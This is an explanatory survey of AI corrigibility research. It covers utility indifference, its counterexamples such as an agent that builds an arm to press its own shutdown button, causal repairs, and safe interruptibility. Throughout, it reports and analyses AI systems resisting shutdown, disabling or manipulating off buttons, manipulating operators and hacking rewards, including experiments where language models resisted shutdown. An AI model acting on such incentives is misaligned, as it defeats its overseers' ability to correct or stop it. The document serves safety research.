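# Alignment proposals broken by counterexamples and formal analysis

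## What a safety proposal claims and how it can be shown to fail

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their designers intend. Several proposed schemes rest on an argument, often a mathematical one. One such scheme is an agent with nothing to gain from protecting its off switch, and another is a pair of systems that argue in front of a judge. Some schemes looked sound until someone described a concrete case in which they fail or proved that they guarantee little. Others had problems in experiments. Most of the proposals, and most of the objections to them, treat an AI system as a maximiser of expected utility, so we need some decision theory first.

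### Expected utility

A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for better. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to that outcome. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, and saying that it "prefers" an action means only that. In the umbrella example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the chance of rain is 0.6. Walking dry with an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10.

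- Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leave it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

The agent takes the umbrella. If the three utilities change to 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. A designer who ranks every outcome correctly can therefore still get the wrong behaviour, because the sizes of the gaps between utilities also matter.

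A conditional expectation is an average over only the cases in which some condition holds. If it stays dry, leaving the umbrella at home scores 10 and taking it scores 5, so E[U | no rain; leave] = 10. An agent that ranked its actions by this expectation would leave the umbrella at home even when rain was very likely, because the average excludes rainy days. Utility indifference, the earliest proposal discussed here, uses the same type of expectation, but the condition is whether the shutdown button is pressed rather than whether it rains.

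### Why a proxy comes apart from what designers want

Designers can't write down everything they care about, so the objective they give a system is a proxy that only approximates what they want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, retells two examples. An agent rewarded for minimising the number of visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. A system meant to stack a red brick on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red brick's top, and it stood the red brick on its end.

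Language models learn from proxies as well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to score well with that predictor. Early in training, high scores go with good answers. Harder optimisation moves the model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the predictor's training data, where the score depends on surface features such as length or an authoritative tone. Training for the highest score therefore also favours answers that the predictor overrates. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

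*Better Call Reward*, a 2026 study of legal-reasoning models, reports a run in which the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 reward calculations while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03.

That run wasted effort but hurt no one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most recorded cases are similarly benign and that designers can usually patch the objective, but they worry about what happens as capability grows. They prove that, under stated conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy over outcomes does worse than one acting in complete ignorance. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary reward rearranges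 the world to suit that reward. To avoid this, designers would have to convey an impractically large amount of information about what they want, or else limit the agent's capability.

Thorstad doubts that the small examples scale up in this way, because language models understand instructions far better than an agent with one hard-coded number to maximise. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours for research in order to cure cancer quickly, and it refused with sensible reasons. This conversational answer shows that a model can recognise a bad plan, but it is weak evidence about what the same model would learn from thousands of rounds of training against a flawed score.

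### Corrigibility and the incentive to resist shutdown

If the proxy is probably wrong somewhere, designers will want to correct the system later. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with such corrections, and set out four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
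2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds subagents (other agents or programs that it sets running), which must be corrigible too.

According to *Human Control* (2023), no algorithm published by then met all of these.

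Maximising expected utility tends to give an agent reasons to resist shutdown and changes to its goal. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It has a reason to stay on because it can't play chess when it is off. Or suppose that a delivery robot will deliver 100 parcels if it keeps running and none if its operator presses the off button, which has a 10% chance of happening. Disabling the button takes the time needed to deliver two parcels. The robot can expect to deliver 0.9 × 100 = 90 parcels if it leaves the button alone and 98 if it disables it, so it has a reason to disable the button even without a survival instinct. Similarly, an agent that maximises U uses U to evaluate a future in which it maximises some other function U*. It therefore rates that future poorly, even if it has worked out that its programmers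 meant U* all along.

Soares and colleagues reject the obvious patch of penalizing the agent for deception or for tampering with the button. The agent would still gain if its programmers held a certain false belief, so it would look for ways to produce that belief without meeting the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues instead want a design in which such incentives never arise.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) count how many goals give an agent the incentive to stay on. Suppose an agent must pick one of three states (off, room A or room B) and stay in it forever. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these states in six ways. "Off" gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the agent does better to stay on. Their theorem extends this to larger worlds. Roughly, where staying on leaves more futures open than shutting down, most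 ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour staying on. The theorem applies to optimal policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) in worlds with finitely many states, and Turner, Smith and colleagues leave the extension to learned policies to later work.

Thorstad replies by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and which it can never leave. The same counting argument then implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland. Either Dreamland is an easy safety device, or counting reward functions reveals little about what a real agent will do. Thorstad adds that an agent may not pursue survival even if survival would serve its goals. For example, money would help with most of his own goals, but he does not rob banks to get it.

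These objections are good reasons not to treat the theorem as a forecast, but they do not refute the parcel calculation. An agent whose utility gives no weight to human control gains by disabling the button, so anyone who proposes a safe design has to show what removes or outweighs that gain.

Tests on language models fit this reading. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) uses as its main example an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all since superseded) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in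 three leading models by explaining how to comply. So the models resisted when shutdown would interrupt their task, and mostly stopped once the instructions were clear. Neither study tested a model with much to gain from disobeying a clear order.

### The form of a safety claim, and how it breaks

A proposal to remove the incentive claims that the system does not do B in any situation that meets assumptions A. Once proved, this claim is a guarantee. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) gives a good example. The agent meets all six items on a list of corrigibility requirements if three numbered conditions hold, the universe is also friendly to the agent's incentive to avoid a certain penalty, and the builders take some physical design measures. All of these conditions are part of A, and leaving them out makes the claim much stronger.

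The claim covers every situation in A, so a single counterexample refutes it, but even a thousand successful runs cannot prove it. Soares and colleagues found a counterexample to utility indifference in which the agent builds a small arm to press its own shutdown button if a coin lands the wrong way. This happens in the same simple model they used to define the proposal, so the claim that the agent has no incentive to cause a press is false as stated.

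In other cases, the proof is correct but its assumptions don't match the world. In one line of work, the machine treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that being off is better. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that this result depends on assumptions about the person's rationality and the machine's uncertainty, and that the machine may ignore the command where the person is likely to choose badly. The dispute is therefore about how people behave and how the builders have the machine model them.

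A guarantee can also be true and hold in practice but be worth very little. An untrained robot lying on the floor is safe, but it does nothing useful. A bound on expected harm helps only if the bound is low enough. A guarantee may also cover too short a period. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that auditing an agent's safety over a finite horizon is tractable. Without that time limit, the safety of an arbitrary agent hacked by an adversary is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine it correctly in every case. A certificate for the next hundred steps may be correct and still expire before the agent causes harm.

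Fixing one of these problems often creates another. Adding an assumption that excludes the counterexample saves the theorem, but real systems may not meet that assumption, or the guarantee may then cover too few situations to matter much.

### The evidence and the proposals

The easiest evidence to produce against a proposal is a failure story, a step-by-step account of one situation in which the scheme leads to a bad result. The tumour example that Thorstad put to GPT-4o began as a failure story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A small formal model gives the story explicit actions, probabilities and utilities, so that anyone can check the calculation. Soares and colleagues chose the shutdown button for this reason, and say that they do not expect engineers to fit such buttons to real agents. A theorem covers a whole class of cases. Experiments with people test what human judges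 and debaters can do, and experiments with trained systems show whether a predicted failure occurs in practice, as it did with the legal-reasoning models.

Utility indifference adds a compensating term to an agent's utility so that the agent expects the same value whether or not someone presses its shutdown button. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, motivates it with the example of a guard whose finger rests on a detonator. An ordinary agent would have reason to take control of the guard. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) puts a human and a machine in a game with a shared reward function, which the machine must infer because only the human knows it. A quantilizer uses a proxy objective to rank the actions a person might take, then picks at random from the top fraction instead of choosing the highest-ranked action. A related practice penalises a system for deviating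 from an imitation of a trusted policy.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides who wins. The main difficulty is obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion that contain an error neither debater can locate. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes how a dishonest debater can use such an argument with little computation, while an honest opponent needs far more to reply. Prover-estimator debate is a newer set of rules meant to remove that advantage.

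Proposers often helped to break their own proposals. Stuart Armstrong introduced utility indifference and co-wrote the 2015 paper that set out its failures. At the same conference, he presented *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, which contains an "indifferent" agent. Paul Christiano wrote *AI Safety via Debate* with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei. He and Barnes reported the obfuscated-arguments problem in *Debate update*, drawing on debates between people. These failures are hard to dismiss as an outsider's misreading. However, critics who share a proposer's way of modelling an agent are less likely to question the model itself.

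## Utility indifference and the incentive to manipulate a shutdown button

Utility indifference would compensate the parcel robot for the deliveries it loses when its operator presses the off button, so that it gains nothing by disabling the button.

### Armstrong's proposal

In Armstrong's scenario of the guard with the detonator, nobody fully understands the AI's goals, so Armstrong wanted a correction that works without any understanding of them. The direct way to make the AI indifferent to the explosives is to set the utility of being blown up equal to the utility of defecting successfully, but this requires designers to recognise defection and work out its utility. Designers who could do that would just set the utility of successful defection to zero or minus infinity.

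He attached it to a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, inside the detonator. The explosives go off if X = 1, which is nearly certain, and fail if X = 0. Now take all the possible worlds that share one history up to the measurement. Write U(E1) for the average utility of those where X = 1, and U(E0) for the average where X = 0. Armstrong leaves the utility u of the X = 0 worlds alone and replaces the utility of the X = 1 worlds with

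v = u − U(E1) + U(E0)

If the AI expects a utility of 80 when the explosives fail and 0 when they go off, the correction subtracts 0 and adds 80 in the second case, so both cases are worth 80. Armstrong proves that the probability that X = 1 then has no effect on the AI's decisions before the measurement. The AI therefore gains nothing by overpowering the guard to prevent an explosion.

He preferred a quantum measurement for two reasons. Its probability stays fixed whatever the AI does or learns. With another kind of event, the AI might work out that X = 0 was impossible, and the formula would then average over no worlds, dividing zero by zero.

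The correction can make the AI accept bets that lose on average. In the comments on *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a post about the proposal on the forum LessWrong, one reader noticed that the AI would act as if X were certain to come out 0, and Armstrong agreed. Suppose someone offers the AI a bet that gains 10 if X = 0 and loses 100 if X = 1. If X = 1 has a 99% chance, the bet loses 98.9 on average. But the correction raises the AI's utility in the X = 1 worlds to match its utility in the X = 0 worlds, where it has won the bet, so the AI values the bet at +10 and accepts.

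The same reader doubted the scheme would help much with the detonator. The guard might have other ways to stop the AI, such as phoning the power plant, so the AI would still have reason to look cooperative until it could survive all of them. Armstrong conceded that the difference might be small. He thought the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first, which would give people some time. He also thought the technique would be more useful for things other than explosives.

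Armstrong expected that an AI that rewrites itself would normally keep the correction when it changed its utility function, but he gave ways this could fail. For example, another agent might threaten to destroy any AI that had the correction, or the AI might raise the value of defecting in worlds where the measurement never takes place.

### A three-step model

Soares and colleagues moved the idea into a model small enough to work through by hand. It has three steps:

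1. The agent takes a first action, a1.
2. The programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o, which includes whether they pressed it.
3. The agent takes a second action, a2.

The agent knows how likely each observation is after each first action. At step 3 it picks the second action, a2, that has the highest utility given a1 and the observation. At step 1 it picks the first action, a1, that has the highest expected utility, taking into account how it will choose a2.

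The programmers start with two utility functions. U_N, the normal one, is their first attempt at writing down their goals, and it may be wrong. U_S rewards shutting down. They have to combine these into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
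4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues assume that U_S is already available, which they admit is unrealistic. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, halting all its machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down could keep part of the agent running for days. The failures below would arise even with a perfect U_S.

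### A fixed reward for shutting down

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose the parcel robot gets one unit of utility per parcel when it stays on, and a fixed reward c when its operator presses the button and the robot shuts down. As before, the chance of a press is 10%, and disabling the button means delivering two fewer parcels.

- Leave the button alone: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × c = 90 + 0.1c
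- Disable the button: 98

If c is below 80, the robot disables the button. Theorem 1 in *Corrigibility* shows more generally that, for any action that sacrifices some U_N to make a press less likely, there is a level of c below which the agent takes it.

Raising c creates the opposite problem. Suppose the robot can swerve at pedestrians. It also loses two parcels this way, but the swerve alarms the operator and raises the chance of a button press to 60%.

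- Swerve: 0.4 × 98 + 0.6 × c = 39.2 + 0.6c

Now the robot swerves if c is above 101.6. Theorem 2 generalizes this result. Soares and colleagues consider the incentive to get the button pressed potentially very dangerous, because the button is meant to let people stop an agent that behaves badly. An agent that can't reach the button itself may do harm on purpose to get someone to press it.

Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, thinks this worry is not so serious and proposes building AI systems that aim to be shut down. If such a system can reach its off button, it presses it and does nothing further. If it becomes capable enough to escape human control, it shuts down instead of harming anyone, so its goal works as a tripwire. This is a reasonable answer for systems that can reach the button, but Soares and colleagues were mainly worried about systems that can't.

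For the parcel robot, any c between 80 and 101.6 rules out both tricks, but the range narrows if the robot gives up fewer parcels to perform them. If each trick takes only a tenth of a parcel, c has to lie between 99 and 100.08. Only c = 100, which is what the robot would earn by carrying on, works however small the sacrifice becomes.

That figure changes as the robot works. If a road closes and it can deliver only 40 more parcels, a reward of 100 for shutting down becomes attractive. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that is initially indifferent to being shut down, but has a reason to prevent it after winning the lottery.

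The post *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains the paper through casino games. In one game, a coin lies under a cloth. A blue box holds $100 if the coin shows heads and nothing if it shows tails, and a red box holds $50. The player gets the blue box unless someone presses a button, which switches it for the red one. Both boxes are worth $50 on average, so at first the player doesn't care whether anyone presses the button. Then the attendant lifts the cloth. If the coin shows tails, the player wants someone to press the button, and if it shows heads, the player wants to stop them. The compensation therefore has to change with what the agent does and learns.

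### A correction that adjusts itself

Soares and colleagues add a term to U_S that depends on the first action:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

The first part, a bonus equal to the utility the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button, removes the incentive to prevent a press. The second part subtracts the utility the agent expects from U_S, which removes the incentive to cause a press. In a longer model with many actions and observations, the agent needs a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history.

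The correction f adds the same amount to U whichever second action the agent takes, so it can't affect which one is best. The definition is therefore not circular, even though f is calculated from the second action the agent would choose, which depends on U, which includes f. After a press, the agent picks the action that U_S ranks highest. This result is Theorem 3, and it satisfies the first desideratum.

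Suppose U_S gives the parcel robot 1 for a clean shutdown and 0 otherwise. Before a press, the robot can jam the button, which lowers the chance of a press from 10% to 1% but means delivering two fewer parcels.

- Leave the button alone: the correction is 100 − 1 = 99, so a press is worth 1 + 99 = 100. The expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 100 = 100.
- Jam the button: the correction is 98 − 1 = 97, so a press is worth 1 + 97 = 98. The expected utility is 0.99 × 98 + 0.01 × 98 = 98.

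The robot leaves the button alone, and it would do so even if a press were far more likely. The general argument takes two lines:

- E[U | no press; a1] = E[U_N | no press; a1], because U is just U_N when nobody presses.
- E[U | press; a1] = E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1], because the two U_S terms cancel.

A first action has the same expected utility whether or not the button is pressed, so the chance of a press does not affect it. That expected utility is E[U_N | no press; a1], which Soares and colleagues call v_N(a1). Between two first actions, the agent always chooses the one with the higher v_N (Theorem 4). It will therefore not give up any v_N to make a press more or less likely.

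The agent obeys the button once someone presses it, and it will not give up any utility to influence whether that happens. Theorem 5 gives a less reassuring description of the same behaviour. Before the agent sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser that believes nobody will.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* also illustrates this with a casino game. A player splits $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the player gets. Before the toss, the attendant changes the amount in the blue box to match the amount in the red one. The player puts all $100 in the red box and doesn't care how the coin lands. The player also has no reason to put any money in the blue box, even though the coin may well pick it.

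### Machinery that ignores the button

The blue box stands for everything that happens after the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is starting a construction project and writing the software that will control the heavy machinery. It can make the software stop the machines safely when someone presses the button, or it can skip that feature and save a little effort. Suppose that skipping it raises U_N by 1 unit, and that leaving the machines running after a press lowers U_S by a million units.

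| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 100 | 101 |
| U_S if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction f | 100 | 1,000,101 |
| Total U if somebody presses | 100 | 101 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button. The correction grows as the outcome after a press gets worse, so the agent ends up one unit ahead whether or not anyone presses the button. Theorem 6 shows that, for any numbers, the agent takes the action with the higher v_N, no matter how small the gain or how much the action reduces U_S.

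The *Pedagogical Guide* applies the same reasoning to an AI that coordinates a fleet of drones. The AI's designers want it to land the drones safely before it shuts down, so they give a careful shutdown a high utility and a reckless one a low utility. The correction cancels this difference, so the AI will put no effort beforehand into making a safe landing possible.

Arbital's article on Armstrong's proposal traces the problem to the minus sign in the correction and recommends never putting a minus sign in front of a utility function. Any action that lowers U_S raises the correction by the same amount, so the agent behaves as if U_S did not exist. If the agent can rewrite its own code, it has no reason to keep its shutdown function.

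This rules out the fourth desideratum. A different correction term would not help as long as the agent must behave exactly like a U_N-maximiser before a press, because a U_N-maximiser would take the extra unit. So the fourth desideratum conflicts with the fifth, at least if "otherwise" in the fifth covers everything before a press. Soares and colleagues don't know how much U_N an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Requiring it to give up as much as it takes would be a bad answer, because the agent might then spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. They note that the version of indifference Armstrong presented at the same conference avoids this failure but still leads agents to act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

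### The coin and the arm

An agent that ignores what happens after a press is careless about shutdown. The same correction can also make it seek a press. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent under U_N if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. After the toss, the agent sees the coin and whether anyone has pressed the button. It has two options for its first action. It can watch the coin, or it can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Assume that nothing else about the button depends on the coin. The agent values each option at E[U_N | no press; a1]:

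- Watch: with the button unpressed, heads and tails are equally likely, so the value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.
- Build the arm: if the button is unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the value is 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

The agent builds the arm, which has no effect on the coin. The coin still lands tails half the time, and when it does, the arm presses the button and the agent shuts down. The correction then credits the agent with what it would expect if nobody had pressed the button, which is 10 with the arm in place. The agent makes the same mistake as the one that left its umbrella at home because its average excluded rainy days, except that here the agent can choose which outcomes to exclude.

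This violates the third desideratum. A variant violates the second: someone has already built an arm that presses the button if a coin lands heads. If the agent leaves the arm alone, the cases where the button isn't pressed are all tails and worth 0. If it removes the arm, those cases are worth 5. The agent therefore removes the arm, which makes a press less likely.

A little arm is harmless, but the same incentive can lead to harmful actions. An agent that can't reach its button could commit to doing something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that people press the button for it. If it realised that people tend to shut it down after what it considers very good news, it would have an incentive to modify those people. As long as the agent can arrange for the button to be pressed whenever a plan fails, it values the plan as if success were certain, however unlikely success is.

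A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* had already raised a lottery version of this objection. A player loses 1 with probability 99% and wins 99 with probability 1%, so the lottery is worth 0 on average. A player indifferent to dying could commit to dying after a loss. The player would then survive only after a win, worth 99, and indifference makes death worth 99 too. On this reasoning, playing with the commitment is better than not playing.

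Armstrong replied that his version blocks the plan because it compares only worlds with the same history up to the measurement X. If the player loses the lottery and then sets off the detonator, the worlds where it explodes get the same value as the worlds where it fails, and the player has lost the lottery in all of them. The commenter agreed.

Armstrong's reply to the objection assumes that the player cannot influence X. Soares and colleagues dropped this assumption when they simplified the proposal. In the three-step model, the button press takes the place of X, and the agent can influence the press. The agent can therefore tie the press to the coin, so the objection holds against the simplified version.

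### Why the theorem did not rule this out

Theorem 4 is correct, and the coin case doesn't contradict it. The agent won't give up any utility to change the chance that the button is pressed. It builds the arm because it calculates that doing so will increase its expected utility.

In their theorems, Soares and colleagues considered manipulative actions that have a lower v_N than some default action and change the chance of a press. Jamming the button and swerving at pedestrians both fit this definition. Building the arm also changes the chance of a press, but it raises v_N from 5 to 10, so the theorem does not rule it out.

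They had warned that some innocent actions fit this form. For example, an agent might put extra work into making a subagent corrigible, which might reassure the programmers and make them less likely to press the button. They also said that many manipulative actions do not fit the form, and they used the coin to show one.

The form makes sense in the first model Soares and colleagues used it for. There, the agent makes only one of two observations, "press" or "no press", so v_N is the value of a single observed case. Giving up some v_N is then a real sacrifice, and an agent that does so to change the chance of a press is plausibly manipulating the button. To handle subagents and other complications, they then allowed many possible observations and redefined v_N as an average over all the cases without a press. The agent can raise that average by causing a press in bad cases, which removes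 them from it, so v_N no longer reliably measures what the agent gives up by taking an action.

### Manipulation as a side effect

Even an agent with no incentive to influence the button may influence it while pursuing something else. *Human Control* models an AI that first decides whether to manipulate its operator and then whether to shut down. The operator is equally likely to want a shutdown or not. Without manipulation, the operator asks for a shutdown exactly when they want one, but a manipulated operator may fail to ask. Manipulation also happens to increase the AI's normal reward.

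The utility-indifferent agent manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever instruction it gets. The correction removes any gain from the operator's silence itself, but the agent still collects the extra reward for manipulation and has no reason to preserve the operator's ability to stop it. The operator's average utility is then −1/4, whereas shutting down would give 0.

*Human Control* also lists conditions under which utility indifference does work. With a large enough penalty for staying on after a request, the agent obeys every shutdown request that it actually receives, and the human does at least as well as a neutral baseline on average, provided that:

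1. After any first action the agent might choose, the human still asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse.
2. After any such action, the agent can still shut down completely, along with its subagents.
3. Whatever the agent does, a request to shut down and a request to continue both remain possible.
4. Whatever the agent does, shutting down would not leave the human below the neutral baseline on average.

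The first condition excludes the manipulated operator, and the second excludes the construction machinery. Designers hoped indifference would prevent both problems, but they have to prevent them by other means before the guarantee applies. The correction then ensures that the agent does not give anything up to influence the button, which is useful but falls far short of the five desiderata.

### What the episode taught about method

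Soares and colleagues found failures in their proposal even after proving, in Theorem 4, that the agent would not give up utility to influence the button, a result they could easily have presented as a solution to the shutdown problem. It helped that they had written down their desiderata before they had a solution. They could check each one separately, and the theorem covered neither subagents nor presses that the agent gains utility by causing. They had also worked out that the agent maximises U_N on the assumption that nobody presses the button, so they could ask what someone who firmly believed this would do. Such a person would not prepare for a press, and would expect a commitment to press the button after bad news to prevent the bad news.

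The same approach is useful for other proposals. A proof that an agent has "no incentive to manipulate" relies on a formal definition of manipulation, so a critic should look for plainly manipulative actions that the definition misses. A definition that worked in a simple model also needs rechecking when the model grows. In this case, the definition failed when a coin was added to what the agent observes.

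Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable if the agent reasoned about what its actions cause instead of conditioning on the absence of a press, and later repairs used this idea. They expected the machinery problem to be harder because the technique depends on compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown. They also suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

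People still disagree about how much these failures reveal about real systems. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the work that Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky did there. MIRI held workshops on the problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody came up with a really good idea. MIRI concludes that trouble throughout a toy model suggests trouble in real systems, because real-world complications don't make the problem easier. It also regrets framing the problem around shutdown. The underlying question was how an agent could add one more yes-or-no answer from people to its preferences without tampering with the answer, and MIRI now thinks "preference-learning problem" would have been a better name.

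Several commenters on the post argue that the toy models' results don't carry over to real systems, because the models assume an expected-utility maximiser with separate beliefs and goals, and people, animals and language models do not behave like one. They think the failures may come from this assumption rather than from corrigibility. A defender replies that expected-utility theory is still the best available formal account of rational agents, and that its imperfections are no reason to discard its implications.

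The coin and the arm refute the claim they were aimed at. Soares and colleagues analyzed utility indifference under favorable assumptions, with a known utility function, a ready-made definition of shutdown and only two decisions to make, and the agent still built the arm. The critics are right, though, that these counterexamples do not predict what a language model will do. Nobody can point to the part of a trained network that holds U_N, so nobody could add the correction. A reader had made a similar objection to Armstrong's original post, saying that an AI's utility calculation would probably not be a separate piece of code that designers could filter.

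## Repairs to utility indifference and general theorems about shutdown

Researchers have tried to repair two faults in the 2015 version of utility indifference. The agent builds machinery that doesn't respond to the button, and it arranges for the button to be pressed if a plan fails. Both faults arise because the agent values a first action only by the cases in which nobody presses the button.

### Fixed weights and the asteroid

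One repair gives U_N and U_S fixed weights, whatever the real chance of a press. With the weights used in Arbital's article on Armstrong's proposal, the agent values a first action at

0.75 × E[U_N | no press; a1] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press; a1]

The agent now has a reason to keep the shutdown machinery working, because software that obeys the button is worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 0 = 75, while software that ignores it is worth about −250,000. The agent also gains nothing just by making a press more or less likely, because the weights of 0.75 and 0.25 stay the same.

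However, the agent can still choose which events coincide with a button press. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. Under U_N, a miss is worth 100 and a strike is worth 0, while under U_S both are worth 0. The agent can leave the button alone, or take control of it and commit to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes.

- Leave the button alone: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75
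- Take control and commit: 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 0 = 75

The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if there is a strike. Strikes then occur only in cases where the button is pressed, which have a weight of 25%, so the agent reasons as though its commitment had cut the chance of a strike from 99% to 25%. Similarly, it could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as though it had a 75% chance of winning.

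### Stable actions and causal reasoning

The 25% in that scheme is arbitrary. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a rule that replaces it with the agent's actual probability of a press. The agent looks for an action that leads to a press with some probability q and is also the best action if the agent treats the chance of a press as fixed at q.

Such an action may not exist. Suppose a strike is equally bad under both utility functions and the agent initially assumes a 10% chance of a press.

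| Assumed chance of a press | Best commitment | Apparent chance of a strike | Real chance of a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Press if the asteroid strikes | 10% | 99% |
| 99% | Press if it misses | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | Press if it strikes | 1% | 99% |

Each commitment changes the chance of a press, which makes the opposite commitment look better, and the agent never settles.

Olah and Taylor's actual proposal used do(), a causal operator from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. With the arm in place, ordinary conditioning on "no press" leaves only the cases where the coin lands heads. do(no press) instead sets the button to "not pressed" in the agent's model and cuts the button's links to whatever would have caused a press. The coin then lands heads half the time with or without the arm, so both options are worth 5, and the agent has a reason not to build the arm if building it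 loses any utility.

A simpler scheme called causal indifference has the agent maximise E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]. Machinery that obeys the button scores 100 + 0, and machinery that ignores it scores 101 − 1,000,000. Causal reasoning therefore prevents both of the 2015 failures in the small model where Soares and colleagues found them.

According to Arbital's article, the agent would probably assign the actual world a probability of zero or close to it, because it can no longer take account of how the button really depends on other things. In *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016), Taylor considers operators who would use a bomb if the button failed to depress. Under do(no press), an operator who wants the agent off may push the button and find that nothing happens, so the agent has a reason to prepare for a bomb. Telling people not to use bombs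 in that situation seemed to Taylor a brittle and unrealistic solution.

Like Armstrong's original correction, causal reasoning can make the agent accept bets that lose on average. For example, the agent may bet that nobody will press the shutdown button even when a press is nearly certain.

### Learners that cannot foresee an interruption

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had more success with a narrower problem. They studied reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error. Such an agent is interruptible if people can interrupt it, for example by making it do nothing for three rounds, without teaching it to prevent interruptions.

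Suppose a robot can take a corridor to a reward of 10 or a detour to a reward of 8, and its operator stops it in the corridor half the time, which leaves it with nothing. What it learns depends on the algorithm:

- **Q-learning** values a position by the best action available there. The robot learns that standing still in the corridor earns nothing, but the best action there still earns 10, so it keeps using the corridor.
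- **Sarsa** values a position by the rewards that the robot actually gets there. The corridor is then worth only 5, so the robot learns to take the detour.

A small change fixes Sarsa. After an interruption, the algorithm updates as if the robot had received the reward it expected from its best action, much like the compensation in utility indifference. Orseau and Armstrong also showed that a modified version of AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, is interruptible, and that these learners keep some of their guarantees of eventually behaving optimally despite interruptions.

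Orseau and Armstrong's work is narrower than the general off switch for AI that some news reports described. As Arbital's article on Armstrong's proposal points out, they assumed agents that cannot modify themselves, so their work doesn't address whether an agent would keep its shutdown function. The agents also don't understand that a shutdown would stop them from achieving their goals. A Q-learner assumes that it will always take the best action, so it cannot expect an interruption or plan around one, whereas a more capable agent probably could.

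### What indifference removes and what it leaves

Earlier work had proved that utility indifference and causal indifference both remove the agent's incentive to control the shutdown instruction. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* compares the problems that remain under each. Unlike utility indifference, causal indifference gives the agent reasons to maintain its shutdown equipment and to avoid building disobedient subagents. Neither gives the agent a reason to keep the human informed, so in the example of the manipulated operator, a causally indifferent agent also manipulates the operator and then obeys.

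Carey and Everitt define a stronger property, shutdown instructability, which consists of obedience, vigilance and caution. Obedience means that the agent shuts down whenever the human asks, even in situations where the human would not normally ask. The other two were among the conditions for utility indifference. Vigilance means that the human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and caution means that shutting down would not leave the human below the neutral baseline on average. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

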